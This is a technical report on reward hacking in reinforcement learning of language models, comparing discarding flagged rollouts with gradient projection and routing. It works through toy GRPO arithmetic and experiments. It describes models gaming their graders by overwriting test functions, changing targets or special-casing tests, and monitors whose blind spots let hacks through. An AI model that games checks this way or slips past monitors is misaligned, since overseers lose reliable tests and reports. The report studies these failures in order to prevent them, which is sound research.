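# Discarding Reward-Hacked Rollouts versus Intervening on Gradients during Reinforcement Learning

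## Rollouts, monitors and the points where training can intervene

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning after the initial training on text, often for mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. Reward hacking occurs when the model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or grader, without doing what the developer intended. If a cheat scores as well as a legitimate solution, the algorithm makes cheating more likely too.

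A developer who can detect at least some cheating can either discard the flagged attempts before the model learns from them or keep them and restrict how they change the model. The second option works on gradients, the computed directions in which each attempt would move the parameters. Most experiments on either option date from 2025 and 2026 and use models of 135 million to 32 billion parameters. Few experiments compare the methods directly.

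### A model that overwrites its own test

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained the open-weight language model Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. Code that passed all the tests earned 3.0 points, and code that compiled earned another 0.5. The prompt mentioned that the grader would call a function named run_tests(). The loophole was that if the model's answer defined a function with the same name, it replaced the grader's version and the real tests never ran.

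Some of the replacements contained only a bare return statement. Others printed the test values without comparing them to anything, or checked only the simple examples in the problem statement. A replacement that raised no error earned 3.5 points, the same as a correct solution. Nobody had prompted or fine-tuned the model to cheat, yet it was hacking by the end of every training run without a countermeasure.

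*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a reward hack using two rewards. The proxy reward is the score used in training, and the true reward is the score for actually solving the task. A reward hack is a rollout (one complete attempt, also called an episode or trajectory) with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Both rewards are easy to compute in the paper's test environment, where the model must combine given numbers into an expression that reaches a target. The model returns a solution file along with the test file that checks it. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, and the true reward is 1 only if the expression reaches the original target using each original number once.

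The definition excludes some borderline cases. In the LeetCode task, a rollout can overwrite run_tests() and also contain a correct solution, which Wong and colleagues count as correct with an attempted hack. If a rollout overwrites the function but its code fails even the fake test, they count it only as an attempt. Where no exact check exists, the definition of a hack depends on thresholds. In a second task, writing short biographies, they count a text as a hack if it scores above 0.70 for detail and below 0.20 for factual correctness.

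### One step of GRPO

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). GRPO compares each rollout's score with the scores of other rollouts for the same prompt, so it doesn't need the second network that PPO uses to estimate the expected score.

A step begins with sampling. The current model, which the literature calls the policy, writes a group of G rollouts for one prompt. Wong and colleagues used 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each, 256 rollouts per step, for 400 steps on the programming task. The grader then gives each rollout a reward rᵢ, and the algorithm converts rewards into advantages:

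Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

The advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group's mean reward r̄, divided by the group's standard deviation σ. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) defines σ as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and ε as a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Rollouts with above-average rewards get positive advantages, those with below-average rewards get negative ones, and the advantages of a group sum to zero.

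A hack's advantage therefore depends on the rewards of the other rollouts in its group. If one rollout in a group of sixteen earns the reward and the other fifteen fail equally, its advantage is about 3.9. If half of the sixteen earn the reward, each of those eight has an advantage of 1. If all sixteen earn it, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, the learning signal fades. So training reinforces a hack most strongly when it is new and the honest attempts in its group are failing, which is the normal situation on hard problems.

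Next the algorithm computes a gradient for each rollout. Leaving out some safeguards, it is

gᵢ = Aᵢ · ∇ log π(oᵢ | q)

Here π(oᵢ | q) is the probability the policy assigns to rollout oᵢ given prompt q, and ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space along which the logarithm of that probability rises fastest. The update moves the model in this direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either case makes the update larger. Practical versions average over the rollout's tokens (word fragments) and clip the update once the policy has moved too far from the version that generated the rollout. Some also add a penalty, the KL term, for drifting from a fixed reference model, though according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) many implementations drop it.

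Finally the algorithm sums the gradients and updates the parameters θ:

θ ← θ + η · (1/N) · Σ gᵢ

N is the number of rollouts in the batch, and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. In practice, an optimiser such as Adam also rescales each parameter's update by a running estimate of its gradient size. The updated model then generates the next batch of rollouts.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, point out that rollouts interact only through the advantages. Once the advantages are fixed, the gradient is a sum with one term per rollout, and a developer can delete or redirect one term without changing the others. Any earlier change to a reward or to the membership of the group alters the mean and standard deviation of the rewards, and so changes the contribution of every other rollout in the group.

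### Where each intervention acts

The interventions act at different points in training. Most rely on a monitor, a classifier that flags rollouts as suspected reward hacks.

| Point in the sequence | Intervention | What happens to a suspected hack |
|---|---|---|
| The data, before reinforcement learning | Dataset filtering | The developer deletes it from a fixed training set |
| The reward | Reward penalty | It stays in its group with a lower score |
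| The choice of samples | Screening | It leaves the group before the update |
| The direction of the gradient | Gradient projection | It can move the model only along permitted directions |
| The parameters that the gradient reaches | Gradient routing | It changes only parameters that the developer later removes |

Penalizing a flagged rollout affects training differently from removing it, which is called screening. In the standard set-up of Wong and colleagues, the penalty is 3.0 points, so a successful hack falls from 3.5 to 0.5, the same score as an honest failure that compiles. Whether the model then moves away from the hack depends on whether another rollout in the group scored higher. Their implementation of screening leaves flagged rollouts out of the mean and standard deviation and sets their policy gradient to zero, though the KL term still applies to them. The policy gradient therefore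 neither reinforces nor discourages the flagged hack, and the batch shrinks by the number of flagged rollouts.

A developer can also choose which rollouts to discard without a monitor, either by comparing each rollout's gradient with a set of trusted gradients or by forecasting how training on the rollout would change the model.

Gradient projection keeps the rollout but changes the resulting update, either by subtracting the part that lies along an unwanted direction or by keeping only the part that lies along trusted ones. Gradient routing leaves the update's direction unchanged but limits which parameters it applies to. In the version by Ward and colleagues, the model receives two added sets of parameters, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. Flagged rollouts update only the forget adapter, while unflagged rollouts update both. After training, the developer switches off the forget adapter,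 a step known as ablation. The monitor's flags determine which parameters are updated but do not affect the reward. Ward and colleagues regard this as the main attraction, because a penalty makes the monitor's output part of the score, so a cheat that escapes the monitor scores higher than one that is caught.

### Two meanings of "offline"

The word "offline" is confusing here because it can refer to two moments. Khalifa and colleagues use it for the one-time cleaning of a fixed dataset. They collected about 16,000 worked solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and trained smaller models to imitate the ones that passed the test. A small share of the solutions involved cheating, and the offline filter deletes those before imitation begins. The filter plays no part in the reinforcement learning that follows.

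"Offline" can also describe a step inside the reinforcement-learning loop. After sampling ends and before the update starts, the collected episodes are held in memory as a small fixed batch. Discarding some of them at that point is offline in the sense that collection has finished, even though the model will soon generate new ones.

"Dropping flagged episodes offline" and "monitor-gated rejection" describe the same operation if a monitor's flag removes a rollout before the algorithm computes advantages. They differ if "rejection" also means sampling a replacement, which would keep the group at full size. "Filtering" is also ambiguous, since Ward and colleagues use it both for deleting examples from a fixed dataset and for discarding flagged rollouts during reinforcement learning.

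This report uses "dataset filtering" to mean removing hacking examples from a fixed training set before training starts, and "screening" to mean removing flagged rollouts during reinforcement learning, before each update.

Screening rollouts during reinforcement learning differs from filtering a fixed dataset in more than timing, because each batch comes from a model that earlier batches have changed. An example that the filter misses in a fixed dataset stays the same throughout training. But if screening rollouts lets a rare kind of cheat through and that cheat earns reward, the next batch contains more of it.

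### What a monitor misses

Monitors include fixed rules, language-model judges and activation probes. In the environment of Khalifa and colleagues, a hack requires tampering with one of the files, so a program can catch it by comparing the files before and after. In the experiments of Wong and colleagues, the main judge read the prompt and the answer and returned a whole number from 0 to 10, and a threshold on that score determined whether the answer was flagged. The experiments also used activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations instead of its text.

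A monitor's recall is the share of hacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest rollouts it flags. On a benchmark of programming rollouts, the main judge had a recall of 67.3% and a false-positive rate of 3.5%. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 rollouts were hacks, the judge would flag about 135 of them and miss about 65. It would also flag 28 of the 800 honest rollouts.

Hacks are rare early in training, so at the same rates a larger share of the judge's flags are wrong. With 10 hacks among 1,000 rollouts, the judge flags about 7 of the hacks and about 35 honest rollouts, so roughly five in six flags are wrong. Screening removes those honest rollouts from training.

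Loosening the threshold catches more hacks but also flags more honest rollouts. At its strictest setting, the probe that Wong and colleagues trained on examples of deception from unrelated tasks caught 13% of programming hacks and flagged 0.8% of honest rollouts. It caught 51% of hacks and flagged 9.6% of honest rollouts at a middle setting, and 88% and 39.7% at the loosest.

Neither rate shows whether the misses follow a pattern. Suppose two monitors each catch 150 of 200 hacks, a recall of 75%. One misses 50 at random. The other catches all 150 that overwrite the test and misses all 50 that alter the problem, so it has a blind spot, a kind of hack that it systematically misses. Ward and colleagues built a very small example of a blind spot, in which a model answers questions such as what colour a banana is and earns a bonus for padding the answer with "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or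 "quite". The monitor flags all of these words except "indeed".

A monitor's random misses and its blind spots have very different effects on training, as the rewards in the LeetCode task illustrate. Wong and colleagues calculated that with a penalty from a monitor that is wrong at random 10% of the time, a hack earns 0.8 points on average, even though one in ten escapes the penalty, while an honest attempt earns about 1.25, given a solve rate of around 35%. A hack that lies wholly in a blind spot earns 3.5 points every time. This difference affects training even if the model has no representation of the monitor, because the advantages favour whichever rollouts keep their reward.

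Recall can also fall during training. In the biography task, Wong and colleagues' probe had a recall of 68% on its test data but only about 30% on the hacks that emerged during training. Recall measured beforehand applies to the hacks in the benchmark, and the trained model may produce different ones.

### Two pictures of where hacking comes from

The choice between discarding rollouts and restricting gradients rests partly on what one takes hacking to be.

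One view is that hacking is a property of identifiable examples: some rollouts are hacks, the rest are not, and the model learns to cheat because updates from the hacks make cheating more probable. If this is right, preventing hacking depends almost entirely on the quality of the labels, and screening out the hacks with a perfect monitor should be enough. The dataset-filtering result of Khalifa and colleagues fits this view. After they removed the cheating solutions from the imitation data, hacking stayed near zero throughout the later reinforcement learning, at least in the one model they tested this way.

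On the other view, hacking results from how updates accumulate. A tendency to cheat may build up from small contributions across thousands of gradients, some of them from rollouts that no reasonable monitor would flag. There may then be no set of rollouts whose removal would prevent hacking, and the developer has to control what the updates can change. Wong and colleagues report a result that points this way: hacking still broke out in four of ten runs when they screened with perfect labels, so that no hack under their definition contributed to the policy gradient.

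That result does not settle the matter, because the screen used a narrow definition of a hack. Rollouts that overwrote run_tests() and also solved the problem passed with full reward, and each one made overwriting more likely. The first picture can still be defended for this task, because overwriting is easy to recognise by name and a label covering every overwritten test would have removed those rollouts. The defence is weaker for a task like the biographies, where the hack consists of too much doubtful detail and each rollout has a little more of it than the last.

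## A worked example: one group of eight rollouts under different treatments

The rewards in the LeetCode task are simple enough that we can work through each intervention by hand for one group of rollouts. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem. Three are hacks that earn 3.5 points, one is an honest solution that also earns 3.5, and four are failures that compile and earn 0.5. Suppose also that the monitor is perfect, so it flags only the three hacks.

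The calculations below are this report's own arithmetic on a toy policy with three possible outcomes. They show which way each treatment pushes the policy without the complications of a real network, but they are not evidence about language models.

### The toy policy

The policy consists of three adjustable numbers called logits, one each for hacking (H), honest success (S) and failure (F). The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit z and dividing by the total:

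p_H = exp(z_H) / [exp(z_H) + exp(z_S) + exp(z_F)]

Suppose the policy currently hacks with probability 3/8, succeeds with probability 1/8 and fails with probability 1/2, so that the group has exactly the policy's average mix of outcomes.

Each rollout moves the logits by its advantage times (e − p), where e is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the other two, and p is the list of probabilities. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) treats this as the regular estimator in its experiments on three-action problems. A hack with advantage A contributes A × (5/8, −1/8, −1/2). If A is positive, this raises the hack's logit and lowers the other two. If A is negative, it lowers the hack's logit and raises the other two in proportion to their probabilities.

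Adding the eight contributions gives a total gradient (g_H, g_S, g_F). For a very small step, the log-probability of hacking changes at the rate

Δ log p_H = g_H − (3/8 · g_H + 1/8 · g_S + 1/2 · g_F)

The bracket is the average push on the logits, weighted by probability. Hacking becomes more likely whenever the change in its logit exceeds this average, which can happen even if its logit stays the same. The figures below are sums over the eight rollouts, per unit of step size. GRPO's averaging would divide each figure by eight and leave the comparison unchanged.

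### Advantages under each treatment

**No treatment.** The mean reward is 2.0 and every reward is 1.5 above or below it, so the population standard deviation is 1.5. The hacks and the honest success each get an advantage of +1, and the failures get −1. Because the advantages sum to zero, the p terms cancel and the gradient is each outcome's count times its advantage, which gives (3, 1, −4). The average of these values, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities, is 9/8 + 1/8 − 2 = −0.75, so the log-probability of hacking rises by 3 + 0.75 = 3.75 per unit of step size. A step size of 0.01 raises the probability of hacking from 37.5% to 38.9%.

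Some implementations divide by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does in its derivation. That would shrink the advantages by about 6% in a group of eight and 11% in a group of five, without changing their signs.

**A penalty of 3 points on each hack** lowers its reward to 0.5, the same as a failure's. The mean falls to 0.875 and the standard deviation to 0.992. The honest success gets an advantage of 2.625 / 0.992 = +2.65, and the other seven rollouts get −0.38 each. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) gives an upper bound of √(G − 1) on the advantage in a group of G rollouts, and the success's advantage is exactly that maximum, √7. The gradient is (−1.13, 2.65, −1.51), its weighted average is −0.85, and the log-probability of hacking changes by −1.13 + 0.85 = −0.28.

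**Hacks masked after the advantages are computed.** The developer computes advantages over all eight rollouts, then deletes the three hacks' terms. The success keeps its advantage of +1 and the four failures keep −1 each, so the remaining advantages sum to −3. The p terms no longer cancel, and the gradient is (0, 1, −4) + 3 × (3/8, 1/8, 1/2) = (1.125, 1.375, −2.5). Its weighted average is −0.66, so the log-probability of hacking rises by 1.78.

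In their screening, Wong and colleagues **remove hacks before computing the advantages**. Here, that leaves five rollouts, with a mean reward of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The success gets an advantage of +2 and the failures get −0.5 each. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a shortcut that confirms the +2. With two reward levels, a correct rollout's advantage is the square root of the number of wrong rollouts divided by the number of correct ones, here √(4/1). The gradient is (0, 2, −2) and its weighted average is −0.75, so the log-probability of hacking rises by 0.75.

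**Gradient routing.** Ward and colleagues' algorithm computes the mean from only the unflagged rollouts and the standard deviation from all of them. The mean is therefore 1.1 and the standard deviation 1.5, which gives the success an advantage of +1.6 and each failure −0.4. Only these five rollouts contribute gradients to the kept parameters. Their gradient is (0, 1.6, −1.6), and the log-probability of hacking under the kept parameters rises by 0.6.

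We can also divide the total among the rollouts. Per unit of advantage, a hack changes the log-probability of hacking by +21/32, an honest success by −3/32 and a failure by −15/32.

| Treatment | Advantages (hack, success, failure) | Due to hacks | Due to success | Due to failures | Change in log p_H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1, +1, −1 | +1.97 | −0.09 | +1.88 | +3.75 |
| Penalty of 3 | −0.38, +2.65, −0.38 | −0.74 | −0.25 | +0.71 | −0.28 |
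| Masked after | none, +1, −1 | 0 | −0.09 | +1.88 | +1.78 |
| Removed before | none, +2, −0.5 | 0 | −0.19 | +0.94 | +0.75 |
| Routing, kept parameters | none, +1.6, −0.4 | 0 | −0.15 | +0.75 | +0.60 |

Rounding accounts for discrepancies of 0.01 in two rows.

### Why perfect discarding can still raise hacking

Without treatment, only about half of the rise in the probability of hacking comes from the hacks. The rest comes from the four failures. Making failures less likely makes every other outcome more likely, including hacks, even if the developer has discarded the hacked rollouts.

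When the developer removes the hacks first, failures lose 0.625 of probability per unit step. Honest success gains 0.344 and hacking gains 0.281, or 45% of what failures lose, even though no hack took part in the update. Hacking gains probability because its logit stays fixed while the logit of failure, the most common outcome, falls.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, describe the same redistribution at the level of single tokens, and their experiments suggest that it matters in real models. They trained Qwen3-4B, the model that Wong and colleagues use, on mathematics problems with updates from wrong answers only. It solved 94.0% of the MATH test problems on a single attempt, compared with 93.9% for ordinary GRPO. The updates didn't directly reinforce right answers, but the model already gave those answers a reasonable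 probability, so they became more likely as wrong answers became less likely. In a task with a loophole, some of the probability taken from failed attempts may go to hacks.

Discarding a sample does nothing to discourage the behaviour it contains. Under the penalty, the three hacks contribute −0.74, which slightly more than cancels the +0.71 from the failures. Screening sets the hacks' contribution to zero, leaving nothing large to offset the failures' contribution.

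In the toy example, screening raises the probability of hacking on hard problems, where failure is more likely than honest success, and lowers it on easier ones, where success is more likely. With s honest successes and f failures left in the group, the log-probability of hacking changes by √(s · f) × (p_F − p_S), where p_F and p_S are the probabilities of failure and honest success. The base model solved about 20% of the problems in the standard LeetCode training set of Wong and colleagues, so failure is more likely than honest success early in training.

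In the toy model, the rise is temporary. Every screened update raises the success logit and lowers the failure logit by the same amount. The odds of hack to success to failure start at 3 : 1 : 4 and pass through 3 : 2 : 2, where hacking peaks at 3/7, or about 43%. By the time they reach 3 : 4 : 1, hacking is back at 37.5% and honest success has risen to 50%. Further updates push hacking lower still. This mechanism alone therefore does not explain a run in which hacking takes over under a perfect screen, but a developer who screens out every hack may still see hacking increase for a while.

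The penalty's weakness is that its effect depends on its size. A penalty of 1.5 points leaves the hacks with 2.0, still above the group mean of 1.44, so their advantage is +0.54 and the log-probability of hacking rises by 2.56. A penalty of 6 points lowers it by 3.12, but also lowers the mean so far that ordinary failures get an advantage of +0.38 and become more likely. If the group had contained no honest success, a 3-point penalty would have left all eight rewards equal and taught the model nothing.

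### The order of masking and normalisation

Hacking rises by 1.78 if the hacks are masked after the advantages are computed, but by only 0.75 if they are removed first, even though both updates leave out the same three rollouts.

The difference comes from the baseline, which is the mean reward that the algorithm subtracts from each reward. Three successful hacks raise the mean to 2.0, so the failures and the honest success both get lower advantages than they would in a group of only honest attempts. After masking, the remaining advantages average −0.6, so the update mostly lowers the probability of what the model did in the remaining rollouts and raises the probability of everything else. Hacking receives 72% of the probability that failures lose, compared with 45% when the developer removes the hacks first. The success logit rises only 0.25 relative to the hack logit, compared with 2 when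 the hacks are removed first.

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu et al., 2025) derives a similar effect for tokens that a batch of rollouts does not include. If the rewards in the batch are negative on balance, the update slightly raises the logits of the absent tokens. A masked hack is in the same position as an absent token, since the update contains no term for it.

Ward and colleagues encountered this problem in gradient routing. Flagged rollouts tend to have high rewards, so with the ordinary baseline, the kept parameters would train on advantages with a negative mean. The researchers found this undesirable for stable performance after ablation, so their algorithm uses the mean reward of only the unflagged rollouts as the baseline. They justify the change by noting that the baseline does not affect the policy gradient in expectation.

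In the toy, that justification holds exactly over all eight rollouts, because the group matches the policy's probabilities. Changing the baseline from 2.0 to 1.1 leaves the full gradient at (3, 1, −4). But the justification fails for the five unflagged rollouts alone. The "masked after" and "routing" rows of the table use the same standard deviation and differ only in the baseline, yet one raises the log-probability of hacking by 1.78 and the other by 0.6. When a monitor filters the terms, the baseline affects what the kept parameters learn, so the change by Ward and colleagues does more than steady the training. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) describes a related effect in three-action problems with no monitor, where two baselines that give equally noisy gradients can still produce qualitatively different learning.

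### Projection in the same group

Gradient projection keeps all eight rollouts and removes a direction from the untreated gradient (3, 1, −4). The result depends on which direction the developer chooses.

The obvious edit is to set the hack's own coordinate to zero. This leaves (0, 1, −4), which has a weighted average of 1/8 − 2 = −1.875. The log-probability of hacking therefore rises by 1.88, half as much as with no treatment but more than under either form of discarding. The update no longer raises the hack's logit, but it still makes failures less likely, and hacks gain part of the probability that failures lose.

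The other choice is the direction along which the log-probability of hacking rises fastest. For this policy it is v = (5/8, −1/8, −1/2). The dot product of the gradient with v is 3.75, and the squared length of v is 42/64, or about 0.656. Projection subtracts 3.75 / 0.656 ≈ 5.71 times v:

(3, 1, −4) − 5.71 × (5/8, −1/8, −1/2) = (−0.57, 1.71, −1.14)

After projection, the weighted average is −0.57, the same as the hack coordinate, so the log-probability of hacking does not change. Projection lowers the hack's logit just enough to cancel its share of the freed probability, and all the probability that the failures lose goes to honest success. The change is exactly zero only for an infinitesimally small step, and the calculation needs the gradient of the hacking behaviour, which a developer training a language model has to estimate.

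### What the toy leaves out

The three logits in the toy example move independently, but a language model uses almost all the same parameters to produce different outcomes. A hack and an honest solution to the same LeetCode problem both start by defining the same class and method, so reinforcing the honest solution may also make the hack more likely. Training may instead separate the two more sharply than it does in the toy example, and the figures above aren't enough to tell which would happen.

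The example also omits clipping, which has no effect on the first update after sampling, when the policy still matches the one that produced the rollouts, but can limit later updates on the same batch. The KL term, which Wong and colleagues keep for screened rollouts, would pull the policy back towards its starting point. Ward and colleagues' algorithm applies the mask to the KL term as well, so flagged rollouts add no gradient of their own to the kept parameters. They still affect those parameters indirectly, because their rewards enter the standard deviation and their unmasked gradients help set the size of the optimiser's steps. The 8-billion-parameter experiments use no KL term.

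The example also covers only one group, and each update changes what the next group contains. If the policy came to hack in seven rollouts out of eight, removing the hacks would leave one rollout with no others to compare it to, so its advantage would be zero. Wong and colleagues note that heavy screening leaves many groups without a usable signal, which shrinks the effective batch.

Routing changes sampling especially strongly because the policy that generates rollouts includes the forget adapter. Suppose each adapter adds its own amount to the three logits. The hacks have an advantage of +1.6, and the algorithm doubles their gradient in the forget adapter, which raises the log-probability of hacking there by 6.9. The retain adapter adds 0.6, for a total of 7.5, twice the untreated 3.75. Two adapters trained without routing would also have produced a total of 7.5. Ward and colleagues double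 the gradient so that detected hacks are reinforced in the sampled policy as strongly as they would be without routing, since otherwise the monitor would indirectly act as a reward signal.

The policy that generates the next batch therefore moves towards hacking as fast as an untreated one, while the kept parameters move much more slowly. The +0.6 describes one step from a shared starting point, and the two policies diverge after that. If the sampled policy eventually produces only hacks, the retain adapter will have no honest successes to learn from.

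### When the honest success also contains a hack

In a variant of this example, the honest solution still solves the problem but also overwrites run_tests(). Wong and colleagues don't count such a rollout as a hack, so even a perfect monitor using their definition would not flag it.

All the advantages stay the same. With the three hacks removed first, the successful rollout that overwrites the test gets +2, the only positive advantage in the group. The failures, which left the test alone, get −0.5 each. Overwriting had a probability of 1/2 before the update, counting the hacks and the success, and its log-probability now rises by 1.25. Screening has therefore reinforced the action that makes hacking possible, and the policy can repeat it on problems it cannot solve, where overwriting the test is a full hack. This is the pattern behind the runs in which Wong and colleagues saw hacking emerge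 despite perfect labels.

Routing has the same problem, because the unflagged rollout updates the kept parameters, and this raises the log-probability of overwriting by 1.0. A 3-point penalty on the flagged hacks reduces the rise to 0.66. The penalised hacks contribute −0.53 to the change in log-probability, and screening loses that contribution because it discards them.

A broader label covering every rollout that overwrites the test would flag four of the eight. The four remaining rollouts are failures with equal rewards, so their advantages are zero and the group provides no learning signal under screening. This avoids the harm but also discards the group's only correct solution.

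The broader label helps more when some attempt solves the problem without touching the test. If one of the failures is replaced with such an attempt, then under the narrow label the clean solution and the one that overwrites the test both get an advantage of +1.22, so the update does not distinguish between them. Under the broad label, the one that overwrites the test is excluded and the clean solution gets +1.73.

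## Removing hacking examples from a fixed training set

Hacks are easier to label carefully before reinforcement learning begins. Developers often first train a model to imitate worked solutions, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. These solutions form a fixed set, so a developer can check each one once, with a slow or expensive test if necessary, and delete the hacks. Two experiments tested this with almost perfect labels, and the results were opposite. In one, hacking nearly vanished from the reinforcement learning that followed. In the other, a model trained only on solutions without hacks hacked more often than before.

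### How a few hacks spread in Countdown-Code

The success comes from Countdown-Code, the arithmetic environment of Khalifa and colleagues. The model returns both the solution file and the test file, so it can edit either one. It can cheat by making the test file's checking function always return True, or by changing the numbers or the target in the solution file. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, one trained model failed to find a solution, so it changed the target to 175, which equals 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

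Khalifa and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the arithmetic, even though their reward had the same flaw.

The researchers then trained those six to imitate solutions by o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it could not find an honest answer. They kept only the 15,599 solutions that passed the returned test, a common way to clean such data. This step could not remove successful hacks because they pass the test by definition. About 187 of the remaining examples (1.2%) were hacks.

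After five passes through the data, the models still almost never hacked. Reinforcement learning on 4,000 new problems then increased hacking, within 100 steps in some models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training, and their true reward fell as hacks replaced honest solutions. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96.3% of attempts when it always chose the most likely next token and in 85.0% with ordinary sampling. The hacking rate stayed near zero for Llama-3.1-8B and below 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

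Imitation only had to make the hack appear occasionally, because GRPO reinforces a rare hack most strongly when the honest attempts in its group fail.

The type of hack also suggests that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to hack from the imitation data. Nearly all of its hacks overwrote the checking function, a trick that o4-mini had used in its solutions. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target instead. Because these are different models, the imitation data may not explain the whole difference.

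Khalifa and colleagues tested how the share of hacks in the training data affected three models of about 3 billion parameters. They built training sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking about 80% of the time at all three shares, but started later when the share was lower. With 5% hacks, Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's at about 40%. With 10% or 20% hacks, both models' rates reached 45% to 52%.

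The results for Llama-3.2-3B suggest that the share of hacks matters more than their number. Its hacking rate stayed below 20% after training on about 187 hacks among 15,599 examples (1.2%), but reached about 80% after training on only 100 hacks among 2,000 (5%). The training sets also differ in size, so the comparison is not exact. The comparison is still relevant to imperfect filters, which lower the share of hacks without bringing it to zero. Khalifa and colleagues tested no share between zero and 1.2%, so their results don't show how many hacks a filter can safely miss.

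### What the filter prevented

The researchers tested countermeasures on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they considered the most susceptible model. They deleted every hack from the imitation data and then ran the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward settled at about 0.78, the highest of any condition.

The filter relied on ground-truth labels, although a simple comparison of the files before and after would have found the same hacks.

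Khalifa and colleagues compared the filter with three countermeasures that act during reinforcement learning: a reward penalty for detected hacks, a warning in the prompt not to modify the test, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt tells the model to use the loophole, and the developer removes that instruction after training. This is meant to teach the model to hack only when told to.

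| Countermeasure | Hacking | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered imitation data | Near zero throughout | About 0.78 |
| Penalty of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 | Below 20%, lower with larger penalties | Recovers and keeps improving |
| Mild warning | Below 20% | Settles near 0.40 |
| Strict warning | Below 20% | Falls to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | Near 100% with the instruction, almost none without it | Drops early, then partly recovers |

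The warnings reduced hacking but also reduced arithmetic performance. A low hacking rate can therefore be misleading, because a model that never cheats but also fails every problem has a hacking rate of zero.

We can work out why larger penalties did better. With a penalty of p, an honest solution earns 1, a hack earns 1 − p and a failure earns 0, leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting. A hack gets a negative advantage only if 1 − p is below the group's mean reward. If s is the share of honest solutions in the group and h the share of hacks, the mean is s + (1 − p)h, and the condition becomes

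1 − p < s / (1 − h)

The right-hand side is the success rate among the rollouts that did not hack. A penalty of 0.75 therefore discourages hacking once the model solves more than a quarter of the problems it attempts without hacking, while a penalty of 0.25 does so only once it solves more than three quarters. On harder problems, even the larger penalty can leave hacks with a positive advantage.

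The penalties also reduced hacking on unfamiliar programming tasks, though not to its original level. Khalifa and colleagues used a language-model judge to identify hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests on the HumanEval benchmark. The judge considered 3% of these solutions hacks for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 38% after the contaminated training and 15% with the penalty. Khalifa and colleagues report no corresponding figure for the filter.

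The filter worked on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which apparently had no other source of hacking. It was one of the six models that did not hack when reinforcement learning came first, so it was unlikely to start once the filter deleted o4-mini's cheats. Cleaning the imitation data would probably not have protected Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which discovered a hack on its own and used it in about 60% of final attempts. Whether a model hacks also depends on the task. Qwen3-4B did not hack in Countdown-Code without the contaminated data, but it learned to overwrite tests in the LeetCode task with no imitation stage.

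### Honest solutions from a prompt that encouraged cheating

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) report the failure in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with the test cases visible in the prompt. One test case for each problem was wrong, so the model could pass them all only by special-casing, which means writing code that returns the wrong expected answer for that particular input. They counted any solution that special-cased a test as a hack.

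To create the training data, they added a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request. In it, they told the model to pass the tests "even if you must special-case your solution" and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini hacked 28% of the time.

The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, and used a language-model judge to filter out any remaining hacks. They also inspected the data by hand and removed two or three special-cased solutions the judge had missed. This left 146 honest examples, each containing the model's written reasoning followed by its program.

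They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples in two ways. In standard training, each example kept the system prompt that had encouraged hacking. In what they call re-contextualized training, they deleted that prompt, so the model learned to produce the same reasoning and program in response to the problem alone.

Standard training reduced hacking on new problems from the same task. Re-contextualized training used the same examples, none of which was a hack, but raised hacking significantly above the baseline. It produced nearly as much hacking as standard training on a set of only hacks.

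That last comparison may exaggerate the effect. A commenter on the post pointed out that the all-hack examples still included the prompt that encouraged hacking, so the model could learn to hack only when told to. Azarbal and colleagues also trained on hacks with the prompt removed, which produced the most hacking.

### What the honest examples still contained

Azarbal and colleagues attribute this to the filter checking only the final program, while training also reinforced the reasoning before it. They found that the reasoning mentioned the test cases in 50% of the 146 examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32% and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers. The model noticed the faulty test and considered adding a special condition to get around it, but wrote the correct function.

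We can write the probability of a full response as a product, where q is the problem, r the reasoning and a the final program:

π(r, a | q) = π(r | q) · π(a | r, q)

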